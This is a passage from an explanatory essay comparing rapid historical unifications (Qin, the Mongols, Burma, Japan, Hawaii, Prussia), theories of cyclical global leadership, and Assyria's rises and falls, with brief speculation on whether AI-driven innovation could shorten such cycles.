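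Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues object that Qin's rivals pursued similar reforms, so reform alone cannot explain who won. They also think geography affects whether alliances work. Europe had several regions strong enough to anchor a coalition, whereas any state that controlled northern China had such an advantage that its neighbours were better off submitting. They cite the third-century AD alliance of Wu and Shu, which held out against the northern kingdom of Wei only until Wei recovered its strength.

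That example fits their argument better than the Warring States period does, because no single state had yet secured the northern plain in the earlier period. Hui's account is better at explaining why the balance broke down when it did than why China reunited so many times afterwards, under rulers as different as Chinese rebels and Mongol conquerors. It also explains less about why Europe had already been divided for a thousand years by 1495, when her comparison begins. She notes, however, that the administration Qin left behind made it easier for the Han dynasty to rebuild the empire.

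### How long each cause lasts

If mountains and seas keep a region divided, the division can last as long as they remain hard to cross. In the simulation, Europe shows no sign of uniting after 2,500 years. But *b* in the formula depends on both the land and how armies travel across it. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues end their runs in 1500 partly because ocean-going ships began to connect the world around that time.

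The effects of an outside threat may outlast the threat itself. China conquered the last major nomadic empire in 1755, after Russian expansion had closed off the nomads' escape route, and remained united until 1911. Europe likewise stayed divided long after the Viking raids ended. Institutions that had developed under the earlier conditions probably helped keep China united and Europe divided.

Choices about taxes, armies and alliances can change much faster. Qin went from its first major reforms to ruling China in 135 years. France's expedients of borrowing and selling offices lasted about three centuries, partly because the crown would have had to repay its creditors and compensate everyone who had bought an office. The Revolution ended them within a few years of 1789, and by 1810 Napoleon was at the height of his power. Someone in 1780 who judged the European balance of power by its age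 would have had little reason to expect it to almost fail within about 30 years.

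## The fastest unifications and what made them quick

Napoleon nearly united Europe, and other rulers did unite their regions about as quickly. In each of the six cases below, a region with several independent powers came under one government or overlord within roughly 30 years. Philip's hegemony over Greece and Alexander's conquest of Persia would also meet this criterion.

The six cases show which stages took time and why the other powers did not stop the winner. They cannot show how common fast unifications are, because they were picked for their speed. Estimating that would require counting every serious attempt, including failures such as Napoleon's.

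### Build-up and final phase

Each unification began with a *build-up*, in which the eventual winner acquired the land, troops, money or institutions its later campaigns depended on. In the *final phase*, it conquered or absorbed its remaining rivals.

| Region and winner | Rivals | Build-up | Final phase | Main advantage | Terms for the defeated | How long unity lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
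| China: Qin | 6 kingdoms | 126 years (356–230 BC) | 9 years (230–221 BC) | Taxes and conscription that reached every household | Qin abolished the kingdoms and sent its own officials | 15 years |
| Mongol steppe: Genghis Khan | 4 confederations and several Mongol clans | Nearly 20 years (mid-1180s to 1202) | 4 years (1202–1206) | Cavalry units that mixed men from different clans | Most Tatar men died; many others joined his army in scattered units | 54 years, until a civil war in 1260 |
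| Burma: Bayinnaung | 5 claimants in the south and centre, the kingdom of Ava, and the Shan hill states | 64 years (1486–1550) | 12 years (1550–1562) | Foreign gunners, paid from port revenue | Many rulers stayed on but owed tribute and troops | 37 years |
| Japan: Nobunaga, then Hideyoshi | About a dozen leading lords and many lesser ones | 17 years (1551–1568) | 22 years (1568–1590) | Large armies with many firearms | Nobunaga destroyed many opponents; Hideyoshi let most keep some land | Still united |
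| Hawaii: Kamehameha | 4 chiefs | 8 years (1782–1790) | 20 years (1790–1810) | Cannon, muskets and foreign sailors to use them | His followers received conquered land; Kauai's ruler stayed on as a vassal | 83 years |
| Germany: Prussia | Austria and more than 30 smaller states | 30 years (1834–1864) | 7 years (1864–1871) | Railways, trained reserves and breech-loading rifles | Prussia annexed several states; the rest kept their governments in a federation | 74 years, until 1945 |

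The dates are partly a matter of judgement, because a historian who already knows who won can nearly always find an earlier beginning. Hui starts Qin's final campaigns in 236 BC, when Qin stopped taking territory piece by piece and set out to destroy its rivals, which would make the final phase fifteen years. This section starts Germany's build-up with the customs union of 1834, but Hui traces Prussia's strength to administrative reforms that began in the mid-seventeenth century, which would extend the build-up to more than two hundred years.

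According to the dates in the table, in China, Mongolia, Burma and Germany the build-up lasted at least four times as long as the final phase. In Japan and Hawaii, the final phase was longer. Japan would fit with the first group only if its final phase were counted from 1582, when Nobunaga died and Hideyoshi took over.

A long build-up did not guarantee success either. Qin modelled many of its reforms on those of Wei, the leading power a few generations earlier, but Wei was one of the six kingdoms that Qin annexed.

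### The balance failed before the conquests

Qin's victory was more gradual than its nine years of annexations suggest. By 236 BC, Han and Wei had each shrunk to the size of a single Qin prefecture, and Chu and Zhao had lost about half their land. Qin had taken most of this territory by starting near its own borders and using each gain as a base for the next campaign. These bases made it much easier to supply an army far from home.

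The balance of power had failed decades before Qin unified China. Wilkinson counts three great powers in 300 BC (Qin, Qi and Chu) but only Qin in 275. Most of the change took about eight years. In 286, Qi annexed the smaller state of Song. This alarmed the other six major states, which joined forces and crushed Qi. One of them, Yan, occupied nearly all of Qi for five years. Qin then attacked Chu and by 278 had taken its capital and the western half of its territory.

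The other states balanced against Qi, which had been the more obvious threat for half a century, and so removed one of Qin's two main rivals. Hui notes that Qin could also claim, during its early reforms, that it only wanted to regain its old place among the great powers. She thinks the danger from Qin was unmistakable after 284, but by then every rival except Zhao was too weak to reform its army and government.

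Wilkinson's date may be somewhat early, since an alliance still drove Qin back in 247. Even so, a small state that had survived by playing Qin off against Qi and Chu lost that option about fifty years before Qin annexed the first of the six kingdoms. At a speed factor of 100, the build-up would last about fifteen months and the final conquests about five weeks. The eight years in which the balance failed would take about four weeks.

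The balance of power in Germany also failed before formal unification. Prussia and Austria had competed for influence over the smaller German states since the eighteenth century. Prussia won this contest in a seven-week war in the summer of 1866, more than four years before the German princes proclaimed the Prussian king as emperor at Versailles.

### What made the final phase fast

Burma offers the clearest evidence that a new weapon can speed up conquest. The Irrawaddy valley had been divided for over 250 years when Toungoo, a small state on the edge of the dry interior, began to expand. Its rulers had spent decades settling refugees from wars further north. In the late 1530s, King Tabinshwehti captured Pegu, a rich kingdom near the coast, and moved his court there. After a Mon official had him killed in 1550, his brother-in-law Bayinnaung had to reconquer most of the realm before turning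 north.

Between late 1554 and 1558, Bayinnaung, who ruled from the south, took Ava, the Shan states in the surrounding hills, and Chiang Mai in what is now northern Thailand. In *Europeans, Trade, and the Unification of Burma, c. 1540-1620*, Lieberman doubts that Bayinnaung could have done this in three and a half years without Portuguese and Indian gunners. The dry interior normally had perhaps three times as many people as the south and had usually attacked it.

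The north had fallen into disorder several times before, including in the 1360s and 1420s, but no southern kingdom had conquered it. In 1404–1406 a king of Pegu fought his way far up the valley, but he had no cannon and no quick way to take walled towns. Bayinnaung took Ava after five days of bombardment, according to a Mon chronicle.

The largest cannon that Lieberman found a specific record of in these wars fired a ball of less than four pounds. His gunners usually mounted their cannon on mounds or towers and fired down into the town. This drove defenders off the walls, which infantry could then dig under or storm.

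The advantage largely disappeared against opponents who also had guns. The coastal kingdoms of Arakan and Ayutthaya hired Portuguese soldiers of their own, and Tabinshwehti failed to take either capital. Ayutthaya then replaced its earth-and-timber walls with stronger ones. It surrendered to Bayinnaung in 1564, but when he returned in 1568 it held out for nine months and fell only through treachery.

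Bayinnaung had other advantages besides firearms. He was the first to lead the combined forces of the four main southern and central states against the north, and the Shan houses had begun fighting over the succession after a Shan ruler died in 1556. He also had more cash, because Pegu taxed foreign trade at its ports, whereas Ava depended on farm taxes, which passed through many local officials. Monasteries in the north also owned perhaps a third of the cultivated land, tax-free, by the end of the thirteenth century.

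Each conquest supplied troops for the next. The Burmese chronicles put Bayinnaung's army at about 10,000 men in 1550, 36,000 for the Shan campaign of 1557 and 60,000 for the invasion of Ayutthaya in 1563. Genghis Khan also added defeated men to his army. He broke up many of the groups he defeated and spread their men through units of ten, a hundred and a thousand, so that they fought beside his own followers and could not easily leave as a group.

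Prussia's main advantage in 1866 was that it could assemble an army quickly. It had five railway lines to the frontier with Austria's province of Bohemia, while Austria had one. Prussian infantry could also reload lying down because their rifles loaded at the breech, while Austrian soldiers had to stand to push each bullet down the barrel. Prussia had built up its railways and trained reserves over decades, which is one reason the war itself could be so short.

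### Why resistance failed

Qin's rivals formed coalitions, but none lasted long enough to stop it. In 318 BC, Qi and Chu led several states against Qin and forced it to retreat, then quarrelled over which of them ranked higher. Two years later Qin conquered Shu, in present-day Sichuan, which gave it a large new source of food. A second coalition attacked in 296 but could not get past the mountains that protected Qin's heartland. Qin gave up some land to end the war and was advancing again within two years.

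Qin also paid officials in other courts to remove the people most able to resist. Zhao held off a Qin invasion for two years, until Qin bribed high officials to have Zhao's commander dismissed. Qin then crushed Zhao's army in 260 BC, and no remaining rival could match it in battle. In the final campaigns, the minister Li Si urged his king to move quickly, before the other kingdoms could recover and ally again. Qin spent heavily on bribes while its armies advanced, and each of the six kingdoms fought alone.

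On the Mongol steppe, Temüjin, the future Genghis Khan, defeated his main rivals while they were divided. In 1201 a coalition of clans chose his former friend Jamukha as its leader, but Temüjin beat it with help from Toghrul, ruler of the Kereits. He destroyed the Tatars in 1202. Toghrul turned against him only in 1203 and nearly destroyed him, but Temüjin regrouped and defeated the Kereits in a surprise attack a few months later.

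The Naimans in the west were then the strongest power still able to oppose Temüjin. Their ruler asked the Onguts, who lived near the Chinese frontier, to attack him from the other side, but the Ongut leader warned Temüjin instead. Jamukha joined the Naimans for the decisive battle in 1204 but left before the end, and the Naiman ruler died of his wounds.

The Burmese case shows how lenient terms can undermine resistance. Several Shan rulers sent armies to defend Ava in 1555, but it fell. When Bayinnaung invaded the Shan states in 1557, most gave in with little fighting, because a ruler who submitted had a good chance of keeping his throne. The same leniency also made revolt easier. Mone sent tribute early and avoided the invasion, then rebelled as soon as the main army left. Bayinnaung had to return the same year to subdue it.

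In the early 1570s, Nobunaga, the lord of a province in central Japan, faced a coalition of several lords, an armed Buddhist league and the shogun, whom Nobunaga himself had put in office. Its members coordinated poorly, and their best general, Takeda Shingen, died in 1573 in the middle of a successful campaign. Within months, Nobunaga had driven the shogun out of Kyoto and destroyed two of the opposing houses.

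Nobunaga controlled about a third of Japan when he died in a vassal's revolt in 1582. Hideyoshi, one of his generals, brought the rest under his control in eight years, mostly by making submission attractive. The Chōsokabe, who had overrun the island of Shikoku, kept one of its four provinces. The Shimazu of Kyushu gave up most of their conquests but kept their home provinces. Tokugawa Ieyasu, who had fought Hideyoshi to a draw, submitted after Hideyoshi sent him his own sister as a wife and his own mother as a hostage.

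Hideyoshi's terms probably helped him move faster, because lords who expected to survive had less reason to fight to the end. But he also started with Nobunaga's lands and could send far larger armies, so it is hard to say how much the terms contributed. The Hōjō, the last great house to refuse him, surrendered in 1590 after a siege of about three months. He ordered its leaders to kill themselves and gave their lands to Ieyasu.

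In Hawaii, Kamehameha's strongest opponents fought each other. Kahekili, who ruled Maui, Oahu and the islands between them, died in 1794, and his brother and his son went to war over the inheritance. The son won, but the war weakened him, and Kamehameha took the islands from him in 1795 in a campaign of a few months. Both sides had guns, so guns alone cannot explain the victory.

Kauai, the most distant rival and the last independent island, took another fifteen years. That was three times as long as Kamehameha had taken to go from first invading Maui to controlling all the other islands. Rough seas turned back his first invasion fleet in 1796, and disease killed much of his second army in 1804, before it could sail. In 1810 Kauai's ruler accepted him as overlord and went on governing the island.

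Prussia isolated each major opponent before fighting it. Austria was its ally against Denmark in 1864. When Prussia fought Austria in 1866, Russia and France stayed neutral, and Italy attacked Austria from the south. Most of the larger German states took Austria's side, so this time a balancing coalition formed, but its members could not combine their forces quickly enough. Hanover surrendered before Austria lost the main battle at Königgrätz.

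The Prussian chancellor Otto von Bismarck then took no territory from Austria for Prussia, which made Austria less likely to seek revenge. He let the southern German states keep their independence, and they signed secret military treaties with Prussia. When France declared war in 1870, it had no ally, and the southern states fought on Prussia's side. Bavaria kept its own railways, postal service and peacetime army when it joined the new empire. Bismarck also secretly paid Bavaria's king, who had agreed to invite the Prussian king to become emperor. The money came from a fund Prussia had confiscated from the royal house of Hanover.

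### Did fast unifications fall sooner?

The speed of these unifications was a poor guide to how long they lasted. The Mongol and German final phases were the shortest, yet both unifications outlasted those of Qin and Bayinnaung. Japan and Hawaii took longest to unify and stayed united longest. Slower unifications may last longer, but six hand-picked cases are too few to tell.

Qin and Bayinnaung also failed for nearly opposite reasons. Qin removed the old rulers and governed directly. In Hui's account, the First Emperor then kept expanding on several frontiers, and the taxes, forced labour and military service this required left his subjects with little to lose by rebelling. Rebellions began soon after his death, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC.

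Bayinnaung left many old rulers in place across a much more varied empire. Lieberman points out that the empire had no common culture and almost no shared administration, so the king could keep distant regions loyal only by sending armies to punish them. Bayinnaung died in 1581, and Ayutthaya rebelled successfully three years later. His son spent about fifteen years trying to restore control, mostly with men from Lower Burma, until famine and constant recruitment had exhausted the region. In 1599 Toungoo, the dynasty's original home, joined Arakan in capturing Pegu.

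Japan and Germany took a middle course that may have worked better. Hideyoshi left many lords their lands but forbade them to fight one another, and he confiscated the peasants' weapons. Most German princes kept their courts and local governments, but the emperor commanded their troops in war. Defeat by foreign powers ended German unity in 1945. Outsiders also helped end the Hawaiian kingdom in 1893, when a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew the queen while United States marines were ashore.

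A unified region can also outlast the regime that united it. The Han dynasty had reunited most of China by 202 BC, four years after Qin fell. In Japan, Hideyoshi died in 1598 and his family lost power after a single large battle in 1600, but the country did not return to the civil war that had lasted a century before unification. Tokugawa Ieyasu, who won the battle, founded a government that lasted until 1868.

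Burma took about ten years longer than China to reunite. One of Bayinnaung's younger sons and two of his grandsons rebuilt the kingdom from Ava. In 1613, about fourteen years after the empire collapsed, they brought the Irrawaddy valley back under a single ruler by capturing its last major stronghold, a port that a Portuguese adventurer had seized. They settled the port's gunners around the capital as hereditary soldiers, which gave the north the weapons that had once defeated it. The restored dynasty gave up on Ayutthaya, which had regained its independence, and lasted until 1752.

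## Does global leadership change hands on a regular schedule?

Nobody united Europe for long, but some political scientists think that leadership among its states, and later among the world's, changed hands about once a century. If they are right, whether AI could shorten the cycle would depend on what set its pace. "Multipolar" again means three or more great powers.

### Modelski's long cycle

The best-known theory of this kind is political scientist George Modelski's *long cycle*. In *The Evolution of Global Politics*, Modelski (1995) asks why Portugal, the Dutch Republic, Britain (twice) and the United States rose to global leadership over the past five hundred years while other states failed to. Each leader had the strongest navy, dominated long-distance trade and did the most to keep order between continents, but did not govern the other powers.

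Each cycle has four phases. First, a *global war* lasting about a generation decides who will lead. In the *world power* phase, the winner sets up new rules and institutions, which most states accept because they want order. In *delegitimization*, these states feel safe enough to resent the leader and build up their own strength. In *deconcentration*, the leader's advantage shrinks and rivals compete for allies, until a challenger brings on the next global war.

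In *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, Mandle (2025) applies the phases to Britain's second cycle. Britain led from the end of the Napoleonic Wars, lost authority between the Crimean War of the 1850s and the Boer War of 1899–1902, and lost its margin of power between 1885 and 1914. The last two phases overlap by 17 years.

Two of the new leaders had been allies of the leaders they replaced. In the wars against Louis XIV, the English navy took over most of the fighting at sea while the Dutch concentrated on land, and the Dutch fleet never recovered its position. The United States replaced Britain in a similar way. As Rasler and Thompson note in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, the main challenger has never won.

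Modelski and William Thompson measured leadership by each state's share of the world's naval strength, and counted a state as the leader when it had more than half. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a chapter of the political scientist Joshua Goldstein's 1988 book on long cycles, lists the years in which a state met that threshold. Thompson had to change what he counted several times as warships changed. The percentages for 1816, 1945 and 1949 come from Mandle.

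| Leader | Global war, by Modelski's dates | Years with more than half of naval strength | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1494–1517 | 43 (1502–44) | 112 warships in 1512 |
| Netherlands | 1579–1609 | 20, between 1608 and 1642 | Passed the previous leader in 1602 |
| Britain, first cycle | 1688–1713 | 5 (1719–23) | Passed the Dutch in 1676; averaged 47% in 1714–50 |
| Britain, second cycle | 1792–1815 | 35, between 1809 and 1890 | 66% in 1816 |
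| United States | 1914–1945 | From 1944 | Passed Britain in 1941; 61% in 1945 and 72% in 1949 |

From 1494 to 1943, one state had more than half of naval strength in only 103 of 450 years, so leadership by this measure was the exception. Britain's first cycle barely meets that threshold.

Naval leadership is also a poor guide to the number of great powers. In 1816 Britain had two-thirds of the world's warships, but Austria, Prussia, Russia and France were still great powers, and no fleet could have conquered them. Modelski's cycles are therefore roughly the time one state can stay ahead at sea within a multipolar order, not the lifetime of the order itself.

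### Wallerstein's and Goldstein's dates

Immanuel Wallerstein and Goldstein use "hegemony" to mean a weaker position than the one defined earlier. Their hegemon sets most of the rules, but the other powers remain free to defy it.

Wallerstein calls a state hegemonic only while it leads in production, commerce and finance at the same time. A state gains and then loses these leads in that order, so it holds all three only briefly. He finds three cases: the Netherlands from 1625 to 1672 (47 years), Britain from 1815 to 1873 (58 years) and the United States from 1945 to 1967 (22 years). A land war of about thirty years secured each hegemony: the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, the wars with France of 1792–1815, and the two world wars.

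This list leaves out Portugal and includes Britain only once. Wallerstein had earlier tried to match each hegemony to a pair of the roughly fifty-year economic swings named after the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff. That version began with the Habsburgs and needed a pair of swings, from 1672 to 1798, in which nobody was hegemon. By 1983 he had dropped both the Habsburgs and the pairing.

Goldstein's *Continuity and Change* uses Wallerstein's three wars to divide its own hegemony cycles, which end in 1648, 1815 and 1945. Goldstein chose these wars because they were the deadliest and most expensive of their time and because each ended in a new political settlement. In his account, the new leader is whichever member of the winning coalition suffered the least damage. The coalition then breaks up, and the next challenger is one of its former members.

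Goldstein also finds shorter waves in the deadliness of war. *Data Analysis 3* uses Jack Levy's list of 119 wars involving great powers since 1495 and divides the period into ten waves, each ending in a peak of battle deaths. Most peaks come late in an economic upswing. Until 1892, wars between great powers killed about six times as many soldiers per year in upswings as in downswings, although the number of wars was nearly the same. Goldstein argues that growth gives states the means to fight bigger wars, whose costs then help to end the growth.

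A hegemony cycle contains several of these waves, but he does not combine them into cycles by a fixed rule. The waves and the cycles each have their own causes.

### How regular are the cycles?

The lengths below follow from these dates. Each scheme has very few completed cycles, except for Goldstein's shorter waves.

| What marks a new cycle | Completed cycles | Lengths in years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a global war (Modelski) | 4 | 85, 109, 104, 122 |
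| A new state's navy passes the old leader's (Thompson) | 2 | 74, 265 |
| Start of hegemony (Wallerstein) | 2 | 190, 130 |
| End of a hegemonic war (Goldstein) | 2 | 167, 130 |
| End of a peak in battle deaths (Goldstein) | 8 | 28 to 65, with a mean of 49 |

Modelski's intervals are fairly even, with a mean of 105 years. If he had fixed the list of wars before looking at the dates, chance would be unlikely to explain this evenness. But several choices about the list make the intervals more even.

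The regular schedule depends partly on counting Britain twice. Leadership passed to a different state only three times after Portugal's rise, and Britain's navy stayed ahead of its rivals for 265 years by Thompson's dates. The war of 1792–1815, which Britain won as the existing leader, divides this period into two cycles. A fall in Britain's share of naval power below half cannot mark the division, because the share also rose above half and fell below it several times within the second cycle.

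The choice of wars matters just as much. Modelski includes the Dutch struggle against Spain but leaves out the Thirty Years' War, which killed about 2.1 million soldiers by Levy's figures, because it falls in the middle of the Dutch cycle. The closest match to the Dutch struggle in Levy's data is the war between England and Spain of 1585–1604, with 48,000 battle deaths. Replacing the Dutch struggle with the Thirty Years' War would change the first two intervals from 85 and 109 years to 124 and 70.

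Modelski has reasons for his choice, since he is interested in control of the oceans and the Dutch broke into the Asian trade during their war with Spain. However, Rasler and Thompson count a conflict as a global war only if power becomes concentrated again afterwards. Every global war therefore produces a leader by definition, and a huge war that produces none is left off the list. Levy looked for wars that threatened the balance of power in continental Europe and counted ten "general wars" in the same five centuries.

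Counting the two world wars as one also makes the schedule look more regular, because they began only 25 years apart. Modelski and Wallerstein treat them as a single struggle because the first did not settle who would lead. That is a reasonable view of the history, but it means deciding what counts as one event after knowing the outcome.

Goldstein's dates involve similar choices. He cites the economist Angus Maddison, who finds that the lead in output per hour of work passed from the Netherlands to Britain in the 1780s and from Britain to the United States around 1890. Maddison names the same leaders as Goldstein but dates the handovers about 30 and 55 years before the settlements of 1815 and 1945.

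### Statistical searches

Researchers have also looked for regular cycles in war data, but the attempts Goldstein describes in *The War/Hegemony Debate 1* disagree with one another. J. E. Moyal reported a 200-year cycle in 1949. Frank Denton and Warren Phillips, using much of the same data, found one cycle of about 25 years and another of 80 to 120. J. David Singer and Thomas Cusack found that between 1816 and 1965, the time since a country's last war had little effect on its chance of entering another.

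Singer concluded in 1981 that "much research on periodicity in the occurrence of war has yielded little result". Goldstein calls this line of work a self-proclaimed dead end because its own researchers had largely abandoned it. He also objects that their methods required a cycle to repeat after a fixed number of years, whereas he expects social processes to go through the same phases in the same order but at varying speeds.

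Goldstein's own fifty-year waves come close to passing the stricter test. He compared battle deaths in each year with those a given number of years earlier, and found a modest correlation at gaps of 50 to 60 years. The correlation either just reached or just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, depending on how he set up the calculation. Levy had inspected the same data by eye and seen no sign of a cycle. Goldstein thinks hegemony cycles can't be analyzed statistically.

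Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, tested both claims with a more demanding method, *spectral analysis*, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths and measures how much each contributes. A true cycle of 110 years would appear as a distinct peak at that length. Silverberg measured naval concentration by the sum of squared shares, as the simulation of Europe and China did for territory. He found no peak at 110 years in naval concentration and none at 50 years in deaths in great-power wars.

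Silverberg found persistence instead. In the naval data, the contribution of each wave rises smoothly with its length, so slow changes are much larger than fast ones. He compares this with the Nile, where years of high water tend to follow one another, but without a fixed cycle like the Bible's seven years of plenty followed by seven of famine. Someone building a dam there should expect long runs of high or low water, but can't know when a run will end.

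A persistent series can easily look cyclical. Silverberg points out that its largest apparent wave will be about half as long as the record. This could explain why economists with 100 to 150 years of statistics kept finding waves of 50 to 60 years. It also fits Moyal's 200-year cycle, which came from 450 years of data. It does not explain Modelski's 100-year cycle, which is much shorter than half of his 500-year record. That cycle more likely comes from his choice of wars and leaders.

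The dates of leadership also depend on how concentrated power must be to count as leadership. When Silverberg varied this threshold, periods of dominance split up, merged or disappeared. He thinks a fairly low threshold best matches the periods that naval historians recognize.

Goldstein defends the idea of cycles by arguing that they need not repeat at fixed calendar intervals. Silverberg objects that almost any random process would then count as a cycle, unless someone can say in advance how the cycle's own time relates to the calendar. This is a serious problem for forecasting. *War Cycles*, a reply to such criticism, concedes that "waves" or "tendencies" would be better terms, but fits curves to the data and argues that there are several cycles. A curve with enough bends can follow the ups and downs of any persistent series, so the fit is weaker evidence of cycles than a distinct peak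 would be.

The theory's forecasts are hard to test as well. In *Long-Term Trends in World Politics*, Modelski (2005) expected the next decision about leadership between 2026 and 2050, but said it might happen without a major war and the United States might win a second term as leader. In *The Past and the Future*, Goldstein saw 2000 to 2030 as a danger zone for great-power war, with the highest risk in the 2020s. He called this a projection rather than a prediction, and expected the pace of decline to vary.

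### What could set the pace?

Even an irregular cycle could have a cause that determines its typical length. Faster innovation would shorten cycles under some of the proposed causes but not others.

The simplest explanation for a regular cycle is the succession of generations. Quincy Wright, who pioneered the quantitative study of war in the 1940s, suggested that a soldier turns his son against war but his grandsons grow up thinking it romantic. The historian Arnold Toynbee thought that four generations might have to pass before a society would risk another general war, which would give a cycle of about 115 years.

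The Second World War began only 21 years after the First ended, as Toynbee admitted. Levy and Clifton Morgan also found no evidence that one great-power war makes another less likely afterward. If generations did set the timing, faster innovation would not change it unless it also changed how long people live or stay in power.

A second possible explanation is the cost of war. Wright and the historian L. L. Farrar argued that states save up for a major war, fight until the money runs out and then have to save again. Farrar noted that Europe's capacity to produce a surplus had grown enormously over five centuries without shortening the cycle, because war absorbed the new technology and became more expensive. On this account, innovation would shorten the cycle only if wealth grew faster than the cost of fighting.

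Debt, by contrast, weakens the winner. Rasler and Thompson found that successful leaders beat larger rivals partly by borrowing more cheaply, while Spain went bankrupt six times between 1557 and 1647. Each victory left the leader with a larger permanent debt. Faster growth would make a given debt easier to carry and so might prolong leadership.

In their later work, Rasler and Thompson treat such burdens as secondary to innovation. New industries appear in clusters, usually in one country, and each cluster drives growth for about 40 to 60 years. The first cluster pays for the navy that helps that country win a global war, and victory helps bring about a second cluster. Growth then slows as the technology spreads and established firms resist change. Two clusters make a cycle of 80 to 120 years.

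This version most clearly predicts shorter cycles. If AI made each cluster last a tenth as long, two would take 8 to 12 years. But the prediction depends on each leader having two clusters, and Goldstein objects that Modelski never explained in his earlier version why there should be two rather than one or three.

It also depends on rivals speeding up as much as the leader. The sociologist Nicole Bousquet argued that a leader's success draws its effort into improving what already works, which gives others time to catch up. The time they need depends on the difference in growth rates:

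*T* = ln *R* / (*g* − *h*)

Here *R* is the leader's strength divided by the challenger's, *g* is the challenger's growth rate and *h* is the leader's. A challenger half as strong as the leader that grows two percentage points faster each year will catch up in about 35 years. If both growth rates rise tenfold, it will catch up in about three and a half years. If both rise by the same number of points, it will still need about 35 years. If only the leader's growth rate rises, by two points or more, the challenger will never catch up. Rasler and Thompson see no reason in principle why a leader could not keep its lead indefinitely.

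| What sets the pace | Effect of faster innovation on the cycle |
|---|---|
| Generations | None |
| Saving for the next war | None if wars become more expensive as fast as states become richer |
| The leader's debts | Possibly longer, because growth makes debts easier to carry |
| Clusters of new industries | Shorter, if each cluster runs its course sooner |
| Rivals catching up | Shorter if they gain ground faster, longer if the leader pulls away |
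| Modelski's later calendar of fixed phases | None |

The calendar in the last row comes from Modelski's later work, which describes each cycle as a process of collective learning. He compares this cycle, whose phases last about 25 years each, to the four-year cycle of American elections. Nothing in this scheme makes the phases shorter when technology improves.

History provides a rough test of the innovation account. Technology advanced much faster after 1800 than before, yet Modelski's longest interval runs from 1792 to 1914. In Rasler and Thompson's scheme, innovation clusters lasted as long in the railway era as in the era of the spice trade, though the later innovations had larger effects.

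American leadership may be an exception. Goldstein judged that by 1980, 35 years after its peak, it had declined about as far as British leadership had by 1872, 57 years after its own peak. But he was comparing only two cases, and the United States had an unusually large lead in 1945 because the war had ruined most of its competitors. Much of its later decline came from their recovery.

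## What the cases share: the steps that took time

If leadership doesn't change hands on a fixed schedule, the pace of change must depend on how soon states recognise a threat, how fast they arm and fight, and how well they govern what they conquer. The cases from Mitanni to Germany share seven steps that took time. Here, "multipolar" means three or more great powers, except in Wilkinson's codings, where it means four or more.

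| Step | Usual time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what rivals are doing | Days or weeks for news, often decades to see who is most dangerous | Qin's rivals still feared Qi more in 286 BC, 70 years after Qin's reforms began |
| Deciding and forming alliances | Months, once states want one | Athens and Thebes allied in late 339 BC, with Philip already in central Greece |
| Moving forces | Weeks or months | Assyrian kings usually led one campaign a year |
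| Raising money and arms | 8 to 126 years | The build-ups of Kamehameha and Qin |
| Winning the war | 4 to 22 years | The final phases in Mongolia and Japan |
| Governing what was won | Decades or centuries | Assyria annexed Damascus about 135 years after King Ashurnasirpal II's campaign to Lebanon |
| Surviving the ruler's death | A new test every 10 to 30 years | Assyria changed kings about every 18 years between 883 and 705 BC |

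The steps overlapped, so the length of an order is not the sum of their times. Qin, for example, took land throughout its build-up. The ranges for arming and winning come from six unifications picked for their speed, so most conquerors probably needed longer.

### Thirteen shifts in the Near East

Wilkinson reviews every shift between multipolarity and a single dominant power in his Near Eastern list. There are thirteen between 1450 and 710 BC. A dominant power rose in seven and fell in six.

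| Dates BC | Shift | How others responded, or why the power fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1450–1440 | Egypt rises | Most states bandwagoned; only Mitanni held out |
| 1400–1390 | Egypt falls back | The king turned to improvements at home |
| 1390–1380 | Egypt rises | Others bandwagoned |
| 1350–1330 | Egypt falls back | The court was busy with reforms and disputes at home |
| 1320–1310 | Hatti rises | Each state resisted alone |
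| 1310–1300 | Hatti falls back | Its subjects rebelled |
| 1120–1110 | Assyria rises | Each state resisted alone |
| 1060–1050 | Assyria falls back | Civil war |
| 890–880 | Assyria rises | Each state resisted alone |
| 830–820 | Assyria falls back | Civil war, after coalitions had failed |
| 750–740 | Assyria rises | Each state resisted alone |
| 730–720 | Assyria falls back | Civil war, after late coalitions had failed |
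| 720–710 | Assyria rises | A coalition formed in time but lost |

Other states formed a coalition in time in only one of the seven rises to dominance. In four others, the states under attack fought back but refused to help one another, which Wilkinson calls "isolationist neutralism". Four of the six falls came from rebellion or civil war and two from a deliberate turn inward, so no coalition caused any of them.

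Wilkinson concludes that the coalitions always failed. This is fair if success means ending a state's dominance, but some of them delayed conquest. One Syrian coalition kept Assyria out of Damascus for years. In 720 BC, Elam, which Babylonia had paid for help, defeated an Assyrian army, and Babylonia stayed independent for another decade. Wilkinson's list also stops at 700 BC, before the Babylonians and Medes together captured Nineveh, the Assyrian capital, in 612, although Assyria had by then been through another struggle over the throne.

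How long a state stayed dominant therefore depended mostly on its internal politics. Its rivals could not determine when its dominance ended, however quickly they learned of the danger.

### Assyria's rise

Assyria rose to dominance three times between 900 and 700 BC and lost it twice, so its history shows which steps were slow. *The Empire Strikes Back* (Palmisano 2023) dates its first expansion to about 1350–1050 BC and its decline to 1050–935 BC, when it shrank to its old heartland on the Tigris. Assyria was therefore starting from a small base by 900.

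Adad-nirari II began campaigning against the Arameans to the west in 901, and by 894 he could collect tribute there without a fight. Ashurnasirpal II, who ruled from 883 to 859, massacred people who resisted and took tribute and forced labour from the rest. His army had reached Lebanon by 867.

Assyria's neighbours began to form coalitions only under Ashurnasirpal's son, Shalmaneser III. A north Syrian alliance fought him in 858 and had lost by 855. In 853, Damascus, Hamath and Israel led a larger coalition against him at Qarqar in Syria, with troops from as far away as Egypt and Arabia. By then, thirty years had passed since Ashurnasirpal's first campaigns. Slow messages cannot explain the delay, because a rider could get from Damascus to Hamath in a few days.

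The coalition fought Shalmaneser again in 849, 848 and 845. It broke up after Hazael seized power in Damascus in about 843 and went to war with Israel. Israel and Tyre then paid tribute to Assyria, but Shalmaneser failed to take Damascus.

A revolt over the succession in 827 ended Assyria's dominance, which the coalition had been unable to do. Shamshi-Adad V had restored order by 820, but he had to accept a lower rank than the king of Babylon, and Assyria's western subjects broke away. Assyria was only one of several great powers for the next 75 years. By the early 740s, some of its governors were neglecting to acknowledge the king.

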